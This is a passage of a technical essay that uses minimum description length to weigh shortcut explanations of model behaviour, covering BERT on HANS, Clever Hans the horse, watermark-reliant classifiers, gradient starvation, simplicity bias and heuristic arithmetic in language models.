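The third step uses the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the hypothesis that allows the shortest complete description of the data. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) traces the principle to a 1978 paper by Rissanen and uses it to describe the mistakes of classifiers. In its simplest version, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives it, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one with the smallest total

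L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number it takes to state the data with the hypothesis's help. This is called a two-part code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) presents it as a message in two parts. The sender first transmits the hypothesis, then whatever else the receiver needs to work out the right label for each input.

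In machine learning, H is usually a trained model and D the correct answers. To score explanations of a model, let H be the explanation and D the answers the model gave. The receiver has the inputs and applies the explanation to them to predict the model's answers. The second part of the message corrects the wrong predictions.

Suppose an explanation mispredicts k out of n yes-or-no answers. The receiver has to know which k to reverse. Singling them out takes log₂ C(n, k) bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses the same expression for the cost of picking out some items from a larger set. For large n, it is close to

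n × H(p), with p = k/n and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the entropy of the error rate p, in bits per answer, and is unrelated to the hypothesis H. It is 0 for a rule that is never wrong and 1 for a rule that is wrong half the time. Using the latter is no better than sending the answers one by one. The receiver also needs the number k, which takes at most 15 bits for 30,000 answers.

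In the invented example of 1,000 pictures, the watermark rule's 10 exceptions took 81 bits to encode and the horse rule's 50 took 286. Once the watermark became rare, the watermark rule had 350 exceptions, which took 934 bits.

The length of the rule itself, L(H), depends on the language used to state it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) considers two-part codes general enough to express any regularity a computer could find, and shows that the shortest totals under any two of them differ by at most a constant. The choice of language therefore can't reverse a gap that keeps growing with the data, but it can reverse a small one, because the constant may be large. For a rough L(H), one can state the rule in plain English and count eight bits per character.

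### BERT's answers on HANS

McCoy and colleagues give BERT's accuracy for each of the 30 templates, rounded to the nearest percent, and each template has 1,000 pairs. BERT answered "entailment" to about 14,700 of the 15,000 pairs where that was correct and to about 13,180 of the 15,000 where it was not. This is enough to score both explanations:

| Explanation | Answers predicted | Agreement | Exceptions | Bits to list them |
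|---|---|---|---|---|
| It answers "entailment" when every word of the hypothesis is in the premise | 27,880 | 92.9% | 2,120 | 11,050 |
| It answers correctly | 16,520 | 55.1% | 13,480 | 29,800 |

The second list is almost as long as 30,000 separate yes-or-no answers, so knowing the right answers hardly helps predict BERT's. The gap between the lists is about 18,700 bits. Stating the overlap rule takes 75 characters, or 600 bits, and stating its rival takes 20 characters, or 160 bits. The overlap rule could be 2,000 characters longer and still give the shorter explanation. Counting the length of defining the concepts each rule uses would favor the overlap rule even more, because a short program can compare two lists of words, while a full account of when one sentence follows from another would be enormous.

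These totals wrongly count the 30,000 pairs as independent observations. Pairs from one template differ only in their words, and BERT tended to give them the same label. For 13 of the templates, its accuracy rounds to 0% or 100%. If McCoy and colleagues had generated 100 pairs from each template instead of 1,000, the gap would have been a tenth as large.

Suppose we count each template once, using the answer BERT gave more often. BERT mostly answered "entailment" for 29 templates and was evenly split on the other. The overlap rule then has one exception, which takes 6 bits to record, and the rival has at least 14, which take about 30. The 24-bit difference is equivalent to only three characters of English, less than the difference in length between the two rules as worded. The larger figure is a fair measure of how much better the overlap rule describes these 30,000 answers, but it greatly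 exaggerates how sure we can be about BERT's answers to a 31st construction. It also applies only to this run of BERT, which has 820 exceptions among the 5,000 pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. The best of the 100 later runs would have about 2,750.

Six templates account for 1,770 of the 2,120 exceptions. One contains the entailed conjunctions, and the other five contain non-entailments with conjunctions, prepositional phrases, relative clauses, clauses after words like "unless" and clauses after verbs like "said". Giving each of the six its own error rate shortens the list of exceptions by about 3,400 bits. Describing each construction in 50 characters would add 2,400 bits to the rule, so the longer rule still gives a slightly shorter explanation overall.

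This kind of refinement goes too far if every template gets its own error rate, because both explanations in the table then need the same list of about 7,000 bits. Each template has only one correct answer, and "wrong 100% of the time" takes no more bits to state than "wrong 0% of the time". The 30 rates then determine every prediction, regardless of which rule they correct. A fair comparison has to limit both explanations to the same simple way of listing exceptions.

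### Pairs without full overlap

An even shorter explanation of BERT's answers on HANS is that it always answers "entailment". Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so this rule makes the same predictions as the overlap rule and has the same 2,120 exceptions. It takes 30 characters instead of 75, and it is also lower, since a system that always gives the same answer doesn't need to read its input.

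But the explanation that BERT always answers "entailment" is false on MultiNLI, where BERT scored 84%. The most common correct answer there accounts for about 35% of the pairs. Even if that answer is "entailment" and all of BERT's mistakes were wrong "entailment" answers, BERT gave that answer to at most about 51% of the pairs. The error doesn't show up on HANS because every pair there has full overlap. A domain meant to test whether BERT relies on overlap has to include pairs without full overlap.

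Adding ordinary pairs is a problem for the overlap rule too. Only 2,419 of the 392,702 pairs in the MultiNLI training set (0.6%) have full overlap. If the test set is similar, the rule covers about 0.6% of it and can account for at most 0.6 of the 84 percentage points that BERT scored.

The lengths change accordingly, and on ordinary pairs the higher explanation is half as long as the lower one. Of 10,000 such pairs, each with three possible answers, the overlap rule makes no prediction for about 9,940. Stating one of three equally likely answers takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so a message giving BERT's answers on those pairs needs nearly 15,800 bits. "It answers correctly" is wrong about BERT on 16% of the 10,000 pairs. Identifying those errors and stating which of the two wrong answers BERT gave takes about 7,900 bits.

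That result shows only that full overlap, the cue that explains BERT's answers on HANS so well, explains almost nothing about its ordinary score. It doesn't show that BERT judges whether a hypothesis follows from its premise, because the receiver in this calculation already has the right answers, and any set of cues that usually leads to them would agree with BERT's answers about as well. Even a simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses got more than half of MultiNLI right.

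One could extend the rule to predict "non-entailment" whenever overlap is incomplete. On the training pairs, with the two other labels merged, this rule would be right only half a percentage point more often than always answering "non-entailment". A graded rule, with "entailment" becoming more likely as more words match, might do better. An experiment mentioned by McCoy and colleagues gives a graded rule some support. Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to MultiNLI hypotheses, which reduces the overlap without changing the correct answer, and found evidence that models rely on overlap. But a graded rule has to specify how much overlap is enough, and one would have to measure its agreement with BERT's answers before calling it the shorter explanation.

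### The horse Hans

Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, concluded that the horse stopped tapping when he saw a slight movement of the questioner's head. In one set of tests, on addition, Pfungst and the horse's owner each whispered one number to Hans, so that neither man knew the sum. They then repeated each test knowing the sum. Hans was right in 3 of 31 tests when they didn't know the sum and in 29 of 31 when they did.

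The domain is these 62 tests, and the behavior to predict is whether Hans was right. Neither explanation predicts how many times he tapped when he was wrong. "He is right only if the questioner knows the answer" fits 57 tests: the 29 successes with knowledge and the 28 failures without it. "He can add" fits only the 32 tests he got right. Listing the exceptions takes 25 bits for the first explanation and 62 for the second.

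At eight bits per character, the 37-bit gap equals less than five characters of English, while the cue explanation takes 41 more characters to state than the addition explanation. The totals are 433 bits for the cue and 142 for addition, so the false explanation, addition, is shorter on the addition tests alone.

The order changes when the domain includes the other things Hans seemed able to do. Pfungst ran the same comparison with numerals, written words and counting, which together with the addition tests makes 195 tests. The cue rule fits about 185 of them with no change of wording, and encoding its exceptions takes 57 bits. The rival now has to be something like "he can read numerals and words, count and add". It fits about 99 tests, and its exceptions take 195 bits. The totals are 465 bits for the cue and 555 for the four abilities. Using only two bits per character would not change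 which explanation is ahead in either comparison.

A small difference in bits can be very strong evidence. The number of bits the two-part code uses for the data is minus the base-2 logarithm of their probability under the hypothesis, so each bit saved doubles that probability. A saving of 37 bits on the addition tests makes the pattern of right and wrong answers over 100 billion times as probable under the cue rule as under "he can add", even if each rule has the error rate that fits it best. The tests therefore leave almost no doubt that the cue rule is the right explanation, though there are too few of them to make it the shorter one.

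Exceptions can also show how to improve a rule. When Pfungst asked on which weekday various dates fell, without knowing the answers himself, Hans got 4 of 14 right. The horse's keeper was present and knew the answers to those four. Changing "the questioner" to "someone present" removes all four exceptions and barely lengthens the rule. The revised rule still fits the other tests, because when the questioner didn't know the answer in those, nobody else present did either.

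### A classifier that reads only the watermark

For the Fisher vector model, we have only the average precision, not the individual predictions, so we can't count exceptions directly. But we can estimate how well a classifier would score if it used only the watermark.

The PASCAL VOC 2007 test set has 4,952 pictures, 274 of which show horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the mark on about a fifth of the horse pictures, which would be 55 of these. Suppose the classifier ranks those 55 first and puts all the other pictures in random order. Under the 2007 rules, average precision is the mean of eleven values. Each value is the share of horse pictures among those ranked so far, measured when the ranking has reached 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the horses.

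The first three values are 100%, because all the pictures up to that point are marked horses. The fourth is only 12%, because reaching 30% of the horses takes hundreds of randomly ordered pictures. The values then fall to about 6%. The average is about 33 out of 100, or about 30 if slightly fewer than a fifth of the pictures have the mark. The Fisher vector model scored 80.45.

To reach 80.45 with the marked pictures ranked first, a classifier would have to average 73% over the last eight values, where random order gives 7%. The watermark can't explain that difference, which presumably came partly from the horses themselves and partly from the hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared the relevance per pixel inside and outside the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects, and found that the Fisher vector model relied more on what lay outside the boxes than the neural network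 did. A deflationary explanation of the whole score may therefore be possible, but it would have to list further cues, and nobody can calculate its length without knowing how many pictures each cue accounts for.

Counting verdicts instead would have made the watermark rule look much better than it is. If, for simplicity, the classifier had been right about all 4,952 pictures, the rule "it answers 'horse' when there is a watermark" would miss 219 horses and still agree with 95.6% of the verdicts. But "it never answers 'horse'" would agree with 94.5%, because so few of the pictures show horses. A high agreement figure therefore means little without comparison to the best constant answer. Specifying the exceptions would take about 1,290 bits for the watermark rule and 1,530 for the rule that ignores the picture.

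Restricting the domain to the 55 marked horse pictures doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. "It reads the watermark" and "it recognizes horses" both predict "horse" for every picture, so they have the same exceptions. The edited pictures do distinguish them, because the watermark rule predicts the model's answers to both edits and the horse rule predicts neither.

### Ranking the capacities

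The last step is to find which surviving explanation assumes the least. Of the three HANS heuristics, lexical overlap requires the least and the constituent heuristic the most, because the latter requires parsing the premise into its grammatical units. The table compares this order with how well each heuristic predicts BERT's answers. The last column assumes that BERT answers "non-entailment" wherever the heuristic doesn't apply.

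| Heuristic | What it requires | HANS pairs it applies to | Agreement on those pairs | Agreement on all 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The words | 30,000 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Subsequence | The words in order | 20,000 | 94.8% | 66.8% |
| Constituent | A parse | 10,000 | 91.8% | 34.9% |

The lexical overlap heuristic is the lowest of the three and applies to the most pairs, because each of the others adds conditions that take more sophistication to check. On the pairs where the others apply, their extra conditions improve agreement little or not at all. Choosing among these three therefore doesn't require trading lowness against length.

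The same heuristic can require different capacities in different models. SPINN receives a parse with each sentence, so to apply the constituent heuristic it only has to check whether the hypothesis matches one of the units already marked. BERT would have to identify those units itself. Decomposable Attention has no access to word order, so it can follow only the lexical overlap heuristic.

The order is less clear for the horse pictures. Unlike the watermark, hurdles vary in color, height and angle, and a horse and rider often hide part of them. Recognizing a hurdle is probably still easier than recognizing a horse, because a hurdle keeps its shape, but both require recognizing a kind of object from many views. If the classifier looks for hurdles, it can do less than its score suggests, mainly because hurdles are the wrong object.

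The cue explanation is lower than arithmetic because Hans needed no grasp of number to stop tapping when his questioner's head moved, but he had to be better at seeing that movement than the people who had come to watch him. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who led the investigation, writes in his introduction to Pfungst's book that he had not expected the signals to be movements. He couldn't believe that a horse would see what an experienced circus manager had missed.

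## When training produces one cue and when it produces many

A one-line rule about word overlap predicts nearly all of BERT's answers on HANS, but a classifier that read only the watermark would get less than half of the horse classifier's score. Part of this difference comes from training. A network learns through many small changes to its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. If one cue soon makes most answers right, training has little left to correct. If no single cue can do this, the network keeps learning and may come to rely on several cues or thousands of small rules.

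### How a cue can stop further learning

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. The gradient shows how to change each weight to lower the loss fastest. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss. For a yes-or-no task, let m be the network's score for the right answer, which is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the gradient with respect to m has size

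1 / (1 + e^m).

This is 0.5 when m is 0, 0.12 when m is 2 and 0.007 when m is 5. An example that the network already answers confidently (m = 5) therefore changes the weights about 1/75 as much as one it is unsure about (m = 0), whatever the reason for its confidence.

Suppose every example has two features that both give the right answer. The strong feature has the value 3 or −3, and the weak one 1 or −1. A simple model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Both weights start at zero, and each training step changes the strong feature's weight three times as much as the weak one's. When the score for an example with values 3 and 1 reaches 5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, so the strong feature contributes 4.5 to the score and the weak one 0.5. With only the weak feature, the model would have needed a weight of 5 to get the same score, so adding the strong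 feature reduces the weak one's weight by nine tenths.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for a case of this effect, in which the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified network when two features differ in strength and the same examples contain both.

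They also show this with two classes of points on a plane. At first, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard remedies did not restore the curved boundary.

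Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to learning from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network that has learned to follow the arrows no longer makes mistakes on the book's positions, so training does not push it to learn chess, even though the book contains the information needed to do so. Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty that keeps the network's scores from growing so large that the examples stop affecting its weights.

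One test of decoupling had networks sort red and green digits into low and high ones. Color matched the answer in 80% to 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, and a decoupled one scored 68.4%. The decoupled network had still learned the color cue, since both networks scored 9.4% on colored pictures with no digit. But it was less confident on those pictures, so the digit could outweigh the color when both were present.

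This is weaker evidence for starvation than it seems. A quarter of the pictures had deliberately wrong labels, so the digit could predict the label at most 75% of the time, which made color the more accurate cue during training. A learner with no preference for easy features would have relied on color too. The ordinary network also didn't use color alone. A network that did would have scored 10%, so this one must have departed from the color rule on at least 14% of the test pictures.

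### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) removed this confusion by making the simple feature no more predictive than the others. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary needed fewer straight pieces to get the best accuracy from that feature alone.

In one of their data sets, each example has 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough to classify it. On the first coordinate, one class lies above zero and the other below, so a single cut separates them. On each of the others, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

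To find out which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some coordinates among the test examples, so that they no longer matched the answers. Performance fell to chance when they shuffled the simple coordinate, but shuffling all the complex ones changed neither the network's answers nor its confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates. Networks trained without the simple coordinate learned the bands perfectly, so the networks were capable of using the complex coordinates.

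The same thing happened with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks got every answer right from the digit and ignored the vehicle. One of them scored 95.4% when given only the vehicles.

"It goes by the first coordinate" is therefore both a low and a short explanation of these networks, with no exceptions to list. The simpler rule is also the shorter one here, since stating one cut takes fewer words than stating four.

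The networks still preferred the simple coordinate when Shah and colleagues limited its accuracy to 95%. They ignored the complex coordinates, which were always right, and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. Starvation alone doesn't explain this, because the examples where the simple coordinate failed should still have produced a gradient. The networks had apparently memorized most of those examples, since they got 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples right. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes the same risk for networks with far more weights than they need, which may memorize the examples that lack the cue.

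Delzer and Bender argue that scarce data make a single cue more likely to dominate. Their watermarked faces included only eight training pictures from each rare combination, so the network had few exceptions to memorize. Most of the evidence for simplicity bias comes from artificial data like these, partly because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, offer a rigorous definition, though only for networks with one hidden layer.

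### Predictive cues and available cues

A network may also prefer one of two features that are equally simple to describe. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how often it gives the right answer, from its availability, or how easily the network can extract it.

They generated examples from two hidden values, each of which predicted the right answer with a chosen frequency. They then encoded both values in the 100 numbers that the network received, and made one value more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. They also calculated how much the best possible classifier would rely on each value. When the two values were equally predictive, the networks relied on the more available one more than that classifier would. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on it than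 on the other value even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while linear models had little.

A mathematical analysis of a simplified network with one hidden layer gives the trade-off. If a is the factor that multiplies a feature and μ is the distance of each class's average from the midpoint, in standard deviations, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger

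a × μ.

A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The less predictive feature is therefore preferred once its amplification factor is more than 1.24 times the other's. The analysis shows only which feature is preferred, not how strongly, and Hermann and colleagues used much larger factors in their experiments, such as 64. A linear model avoids the bias because it can give a weakly amplified feature a larger weight. Neither feature is always right in these data, so training keeps adjusting the weights in that direction. In the earlier example with values of 3 and 1, by contrast, either feature alone can bring the loss close to zero.

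Hermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of a circle and a square, each with a color that indicated the answer. An image network relied on the color of the larger shape, even when that color was less reliable. "It goes by the circle's color" is no lower or shorter than "it goes by the square's color", so neither measure would have predicted which color the network used.

Availability matters in photographs too. Hermann and colleagues trained a network to classify birds. When they made the background more predictive, the network's accuracy on pictures with misleading backgrounds fell much more than the best possible classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its color made the network rely more on the bird.

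*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a way to measure availability in realistic data, where researchers don't control the hidden values. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a small training step on one example would change the output on every other example. If a step on one picture with a green background changes the output on most other pictures with green backgrounds, the network can learn that cue quickly. The paper measures how well a cue lines up with the patterns in the table that training changes fastest. Researchers can then compare the availability of a suspected cue with that of the right answer, but they still have to name the cue and label the examples that have it.

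### Two cues in the same picture

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a data set with two cues. Each picture shows a car in the center, and the task is to say whether it is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The cues are the background, which is an urban or country scene, and an urban or country object beside the car, such as a fireplug or a cow. In training, the background and the object each matched the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. In the test set, each matched it half the time.

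The table gives the results for an ordinary network, worked out from the drops in accuracy that Li, Evtimov and colleagues report.

| Which cues match the car | Share of training pictures | Correct test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object | 90.25% | about 99% |
| Object only | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| Background only | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| Neither | 0.25% | 28.4% |

The network's accuracy was 97.6% on pictures mixed in the same proportions as the training set. It fell by about 15 points when only the background was misleading, by about 11 when only the added object was, and by 69 when both were. Someone who tested one cue at a time would have concluded that the network mostly recognized the cars.

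These figures are enough to compare four explanations of the network's answers on the balanced test set. "It goes by the car" matches 74% of the answers, "it goes by the background" 69%, "it goes by the object" 67%, and "it goes by any two of car, background and object that agree" 85%. The last rule is 41 characters longer than the one about the car, but it leaves fewer exceptions to list, so under the two-part code it becomes the shorter explanation after about 1,500 pictures. An explanation can therefore include a second cue without becoming unwieldy, as long as one simple rule combines the cues.

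Learning both cues also reduced the network's training error, because the background indicated the wrong answer in one training picture in twenty, and the object was usually right in those. The background was the more available cue, and after one pass through the data, the network's answers matched it in 82.6% of the validation pictures and matched the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%.

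Li, Evtimov and colleagues then tried to correct the network with Group DRO, which gives extra weight to the combinations with the most errors. With labels only for the background, Group DRO reduced the loss due to a misleading background from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the loss due to a misleading object rose from 11.3 points to 26.9. Averaged equally over the four rows of the table, accuracy was about 75% both before and after, so the correction had moved the network from one cue toward the other without making it better at recognizing cars. With labels for both cues, Group DRO reduced both losses, but accuracy on pictures with the training proportions fell by six points.

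Their method adds a separate final layer for each known cue and another classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. It reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues were misleading to 5.9 points. But it requires a list of the cues in advance, and each added cue needs another layer.

Chest X-rays may be a medical example of data with several cues. Li, Evtimov and colleagues count them as such and cite work from 2021 in which models that diagnosed COVID-19 did much worse once cues such as hospital tags were removed. This fits with the models that still worked when the lungs were covered, but a fall in accuracy doesn't show how many of a model's diagnoses each cue explains.

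### Cartons, watermarks and texture

Li, Evtimov and colleagues also found a watermark in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have Chinese writing across the center, often the name of a carton factory. When the researchers added similar writing to every validation picture, a standard network's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while its accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

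The watermark affects the network's answers, but the rule "answer 'carton' when the watermark is present" fits very few of them and explains almost none of the ordinary test behavior. Adding the watermark to pictures raised the average probability of "carton" from 0.07% to about 7.6%. The watermark may have lowered accuracy in other ways, for example by covering part of the object. No carton in the original validation set has the watermark, so detecting it can't account for any of the network's success there.

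A much better-known explanation is that image networks classify by texture, for example labeling a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Hermann and colleagues trace this explanation to several studies from 2018 onward, including one by Geirhos and others. It is the lower explanation, but it is longer than "it reads the watermark" because predicting an answer requires a description of the texture that goes with each of the 1,000 classes.

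Later work complicated the claim. Hermann and colleagues report that in the pictures Tartaglini and colleagues tested in 2022, the misleading texture filled the background as well as the object. As Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background, the networks relied more on shape. Fading it should have made no difference if the networks had relied only on the object's texture. A rule for when networks rely on texture therefore has to include how much of the picture the texture covers.

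Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that a network's accuracy fell by 69 points, from 76% to about 7%, when an image-processing program replaced the textures in ImageNet pictures. This seems to support the original claim strongly, but such a program can also change colors and blur outlines, so the fall may not be due to texture alone. The 69 points also can't be treated as texture's share of the network's success. The same network lost 25 points when the researchers added the watermark, and the two losses total 94 points, which is more than its original accuracy of 76%.

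They also found that training against the texture cue raised the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 points to 36. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so the increase is only three pictures. The experiment with urban and country cars is much better evidence that suppressing one cue can strengthen another.

Hermann and colleagues suggest that networks favor whatever covers more of the picture, which could explain some of these findings. Textures and backgrounds usually cover a lot, and another study they cite found that when a picture contained two objects from different classes, networks tended to name the larger one. If this held generally, one rule could replace several. The carton watermark doesn't fit the rule easily, because it is only a line of transparent writing.

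### Arithmetic from thousands of small rules

When language models do arithmetic, the lower explanation is extremely long. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, investigated how four models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They concluded that the models combine many narrow heuristics, rather than following a general method or remembering each answer.

They first looked for the parts of each model that matter. While the model processed one problem, they replaced the activity of a single component with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The components with large effects form what they call a circuit. To test it, they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with average values and calculated its faithfulness,

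F = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (score with the whole model − score with nothing).

The score measures how strongly the model favors the correct answer relative to its top choice, and "nothing" means every component has its average activity. F averaged 0.96 across the four arithmetic operations.

They then examined individual neurons in Llama 3 8B, the smaller of the two Llama models they studied. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for high faithfulness, a total of 3,200 for each operation. Many respond to a recognizable pattern in the numbers. One activates for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. No such neuron determines the answer 158 by itself, but many small contributions can add up to give it the highest score. A program classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons as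 heuristics, counting a neuron if the problems that activated it overlapped sufficiently with those a heuristic would predict.

The 96% measures how well some of the model's components reproduce its preference for the right answer when the rest are disabled. The 91% is the share of important neurons that fit a description. Neither figure measures the share of answers a person could predict from a written list of the heuristics.

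Such a list would take about 930,000 bits for subtraction alone, at 40 characters for each of the roughly 2,900 classified neurons, and it would still leave out how strongly each neuron affects the answer. A table of all 501,501 subtractions with numbers from 0 to 1,000 and no negative results would take about 5 million bits. "It subtracts" takes 96 bits, and even a full set of instructions for subtraction would fit in a few hundred characters. The heuristics are therefore a shorter explanation than the table but a far longer one than subtraction. Subtraction also matches every answer the model gave on the problems that Nikankin and colleagues used to find the circuit, because they chose only problems that the model answered correctly.

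The greater length of their account of the mechanism doesn't count against it, since it rests on what happened when they interfered with the model. But it isn't entirely clear how low that account is. Noticing that 226 − 68 lies between 150 and 180 requires a rough subtraction. Each neuron does something simpler than subtraction, but the layers before it may do much of the computation.

The size of the gradient may explain why training produced many rules here and only one in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Their simple coordinate was enough to choose between two answers, so the loss could fall almost to zero. A heuristic that narrows the result to between 150 and 180 still leaves 31 possible answers. A model that treated them as equally likely would give the right one a probability of about 3%, so nearly all of the gradient would remain for learning further rules. Nikankin and colleagues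 found heuristics throughout training that gradually approached the final set, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish the cause.

### Signs that an explanation is growing long

If one cue accounts for a model's behavior, the model's accuracy should fall sharply when that cue is removed. Shah and colleagues' networks fell to chance when the simple coordinate no longer matched the answers. The car network still got 82.3% right when the background was misleading, so the explanation "it goes by the background" has many exceptions. A small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the remaining correct answers come from the right feature, though, because the model may be using another cue instead. Researchers can only find this out by removing suspected cues together as well as separately.

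Another warning sign is that each new failure requires its own rule. A rule is worth adding if it is shorter than the list of exceptions it removes, as the rule about the object beside the car was. The rule about the carton watermark covers one class out of 1,000 and removes no exceptions on ordinary test pictures. An account of image networks that lists texture, backgrounds and watermarks may be correct about each experiment and still predict few of a network's answers on ordinary pictures.

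A rule may also fit the results that suggested it and fail on new ones. The rule that the car network goes by any two features that agree came from the four accuracy figures it fits so well. For the network that Group DRO corrected using only background labels, the rule's agreement falls from about 85% to 80%, so it needs different exceptions for a network trained on the same pictures. For arithmetic, the most useful new predictions would be about mistakes, and Nikankin and colleagues do study when the heuristics fail. "It subtracts" predicts no wrong answers, so a list of heuristics would justify its length if it could predict which problems a model gets wrong and what it answers instead.

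## What the solved cases show about preferring lower explanations

The best-known Clever Hans predictors, like Hans himself, deserved less credit than their performance suggested. How these solved cases came to be known, and what settled each of them, determines whether they support a general rule that when a system does something impressive and nobody knows how, we should presume the lower of the available explanations is true.

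### The argument from the record

The argument is strongest for models trained on part of a collection and tested on the rest. Such models have repeatedly achieved impressive scores by relying on cues. A model could diagnose Alzheimer's disease from the silences in the Pitt recordings. BERT chose warrants for arguments almost as well as untrained people, but fell to chance when each warrant was right as often as it was wrong.

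Animal research has older examples. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by small differences in color. Rats see color poorly, and these were smelling the paint. Adult meerkats seem to teach their young to hunt by bringing dead or disabled prey to young pups and live prey to older ones. They can do this without any idea of what a pup knows, because they respond to begging calls that change as the pup grows.

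People also tend to give models too much credit. Nobody reported the horse watermarks for years, and many of Adebayo and colleagues' participants were willing to recommend faulty dog classifiers. If most mistakes are of this kind, presuming the lower explanation by default should correct some of them.

Both the number of solved cases and a training mechanism support the argument. In gradient starvation, a strong cue slows the learning of other features, which is a reason to expect more such cases wherever the data contain a sufficient cue.

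### How a case gets into the record

Counting published cases is unreliable because researchers publish a Clever Hans case when they have found a cue. Suppose they examine 1,000 classifiers, of which 100 owe most of their success to a cue. They find the cue in 60 of these and publish all 60 cases. They publish only six of the other 900 because there is little to write about. In the published literature, 60 of 66 classifiers, or 91%, would rely mostly on a cue, when the true share is 10%.

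The true share could also be higher than the share in the published cases. Researchers miss cues that they don't think of and that attribution maps don't reveal, such as the slight blur that Adebayo and colleagues planted. Since nobody knows how large either distortion is, we can't tell from the published cases how often a new model's success is due to a shortcut.

Studies that test a whole list of data sets and report every result are more informative. Poliak and colleagues' results on ten data sets show how often a cue was available, but not how often models with the full input used it. On all three of Elazar and colleagues' collections of reading questions, it would have been wrong to presume from the strong baselines that models with the full input ignored part of it.

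In some animal cases, the higher explanation also turned out to be right. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, gives the example of Karl von Frisch, who spent decades establishing that honeybees communicate the location and quality of food by dancing. A lower explanation, that bees follow the scent on returning foragers, was available throughout that time. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might not have discovered the dance language if he had accepted it at the start.

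### Two merits and one winner

Even a complete record of solved cases would not show whether their explanations succeeded because they were lower or because they were shorter. If two weather forecasters make the same forecast every day and are always right, their record gives no reason to trust one over the other on the first day they disagree. The overlap rule for BERT's answers on HANS was both the lower explanation and the shorter one, as was the cue explanation of Hans over all 195 tests. These successes therefore support "presume the lower explanation" and "presume the shorter explanation" equally, and they can't show which to follow when the two conflict.

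Only cases where the lower explanation is longer can show whether to prefer lower or shorter explanations, and the results are mixed. On Hans's addition tests alone, the cue explanation was longer but true. Nikankin and colleagues' evidence that language models do arithmetic with thousands of narrow heuristics also favors a lower but longer explanation. But the lower, longer explanation fails in two other cases. A lookup table is a false explanation of how a calculator works, and the rule about full overlap accounts for almost none of BERT's success on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. Four examples can't establish how often each preference is right, but they show that neither always is.

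An unsettled dispute about chimpanzees has the same structure. In experiments published in 2006, a person took food away on seeing or hearing a chimpanzee reach for it, and the chimpanzees chose ways of reaching that the person could not detect. They may have understood what the person could see and hear, or they may have learned how to respond to the person's behavior without thinking about the person's mind. The second explanation is lower, but its critics object that it needs a different rule for each experiment, while the first covers them all. If the critics are right, the lower explanation is the longer one. The watermark and HANS cases don't help to settle this dispute, because the lower explanation was also the shorter one in those cases.

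It is also doubtful that brevity itself decided the solved cases. The overlap rule took longer to state than its rival, "it answers correctly," and was preferred only because it had far fewer exceptions and so predicted BERT's answers far better. This fits the philosopher Elliott Sober's view, which Fitzpatrick is sympathetic to, that when simplicity seems to play a legitimate part in choosing a theory, the choice usually rests on some other consideration.

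### What settled the cases

In the best-known case, someone who presumed that both of Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse classifiers relied on the watermark would have been right about the Fisher vector model and wrong about the neural network. Cutting the watermark out distinguished the two models. Pfungst's whispered numbers, Niven and Kao's negated claims and the HANS pairs also set up situations in which the rival explanations predicted different results.

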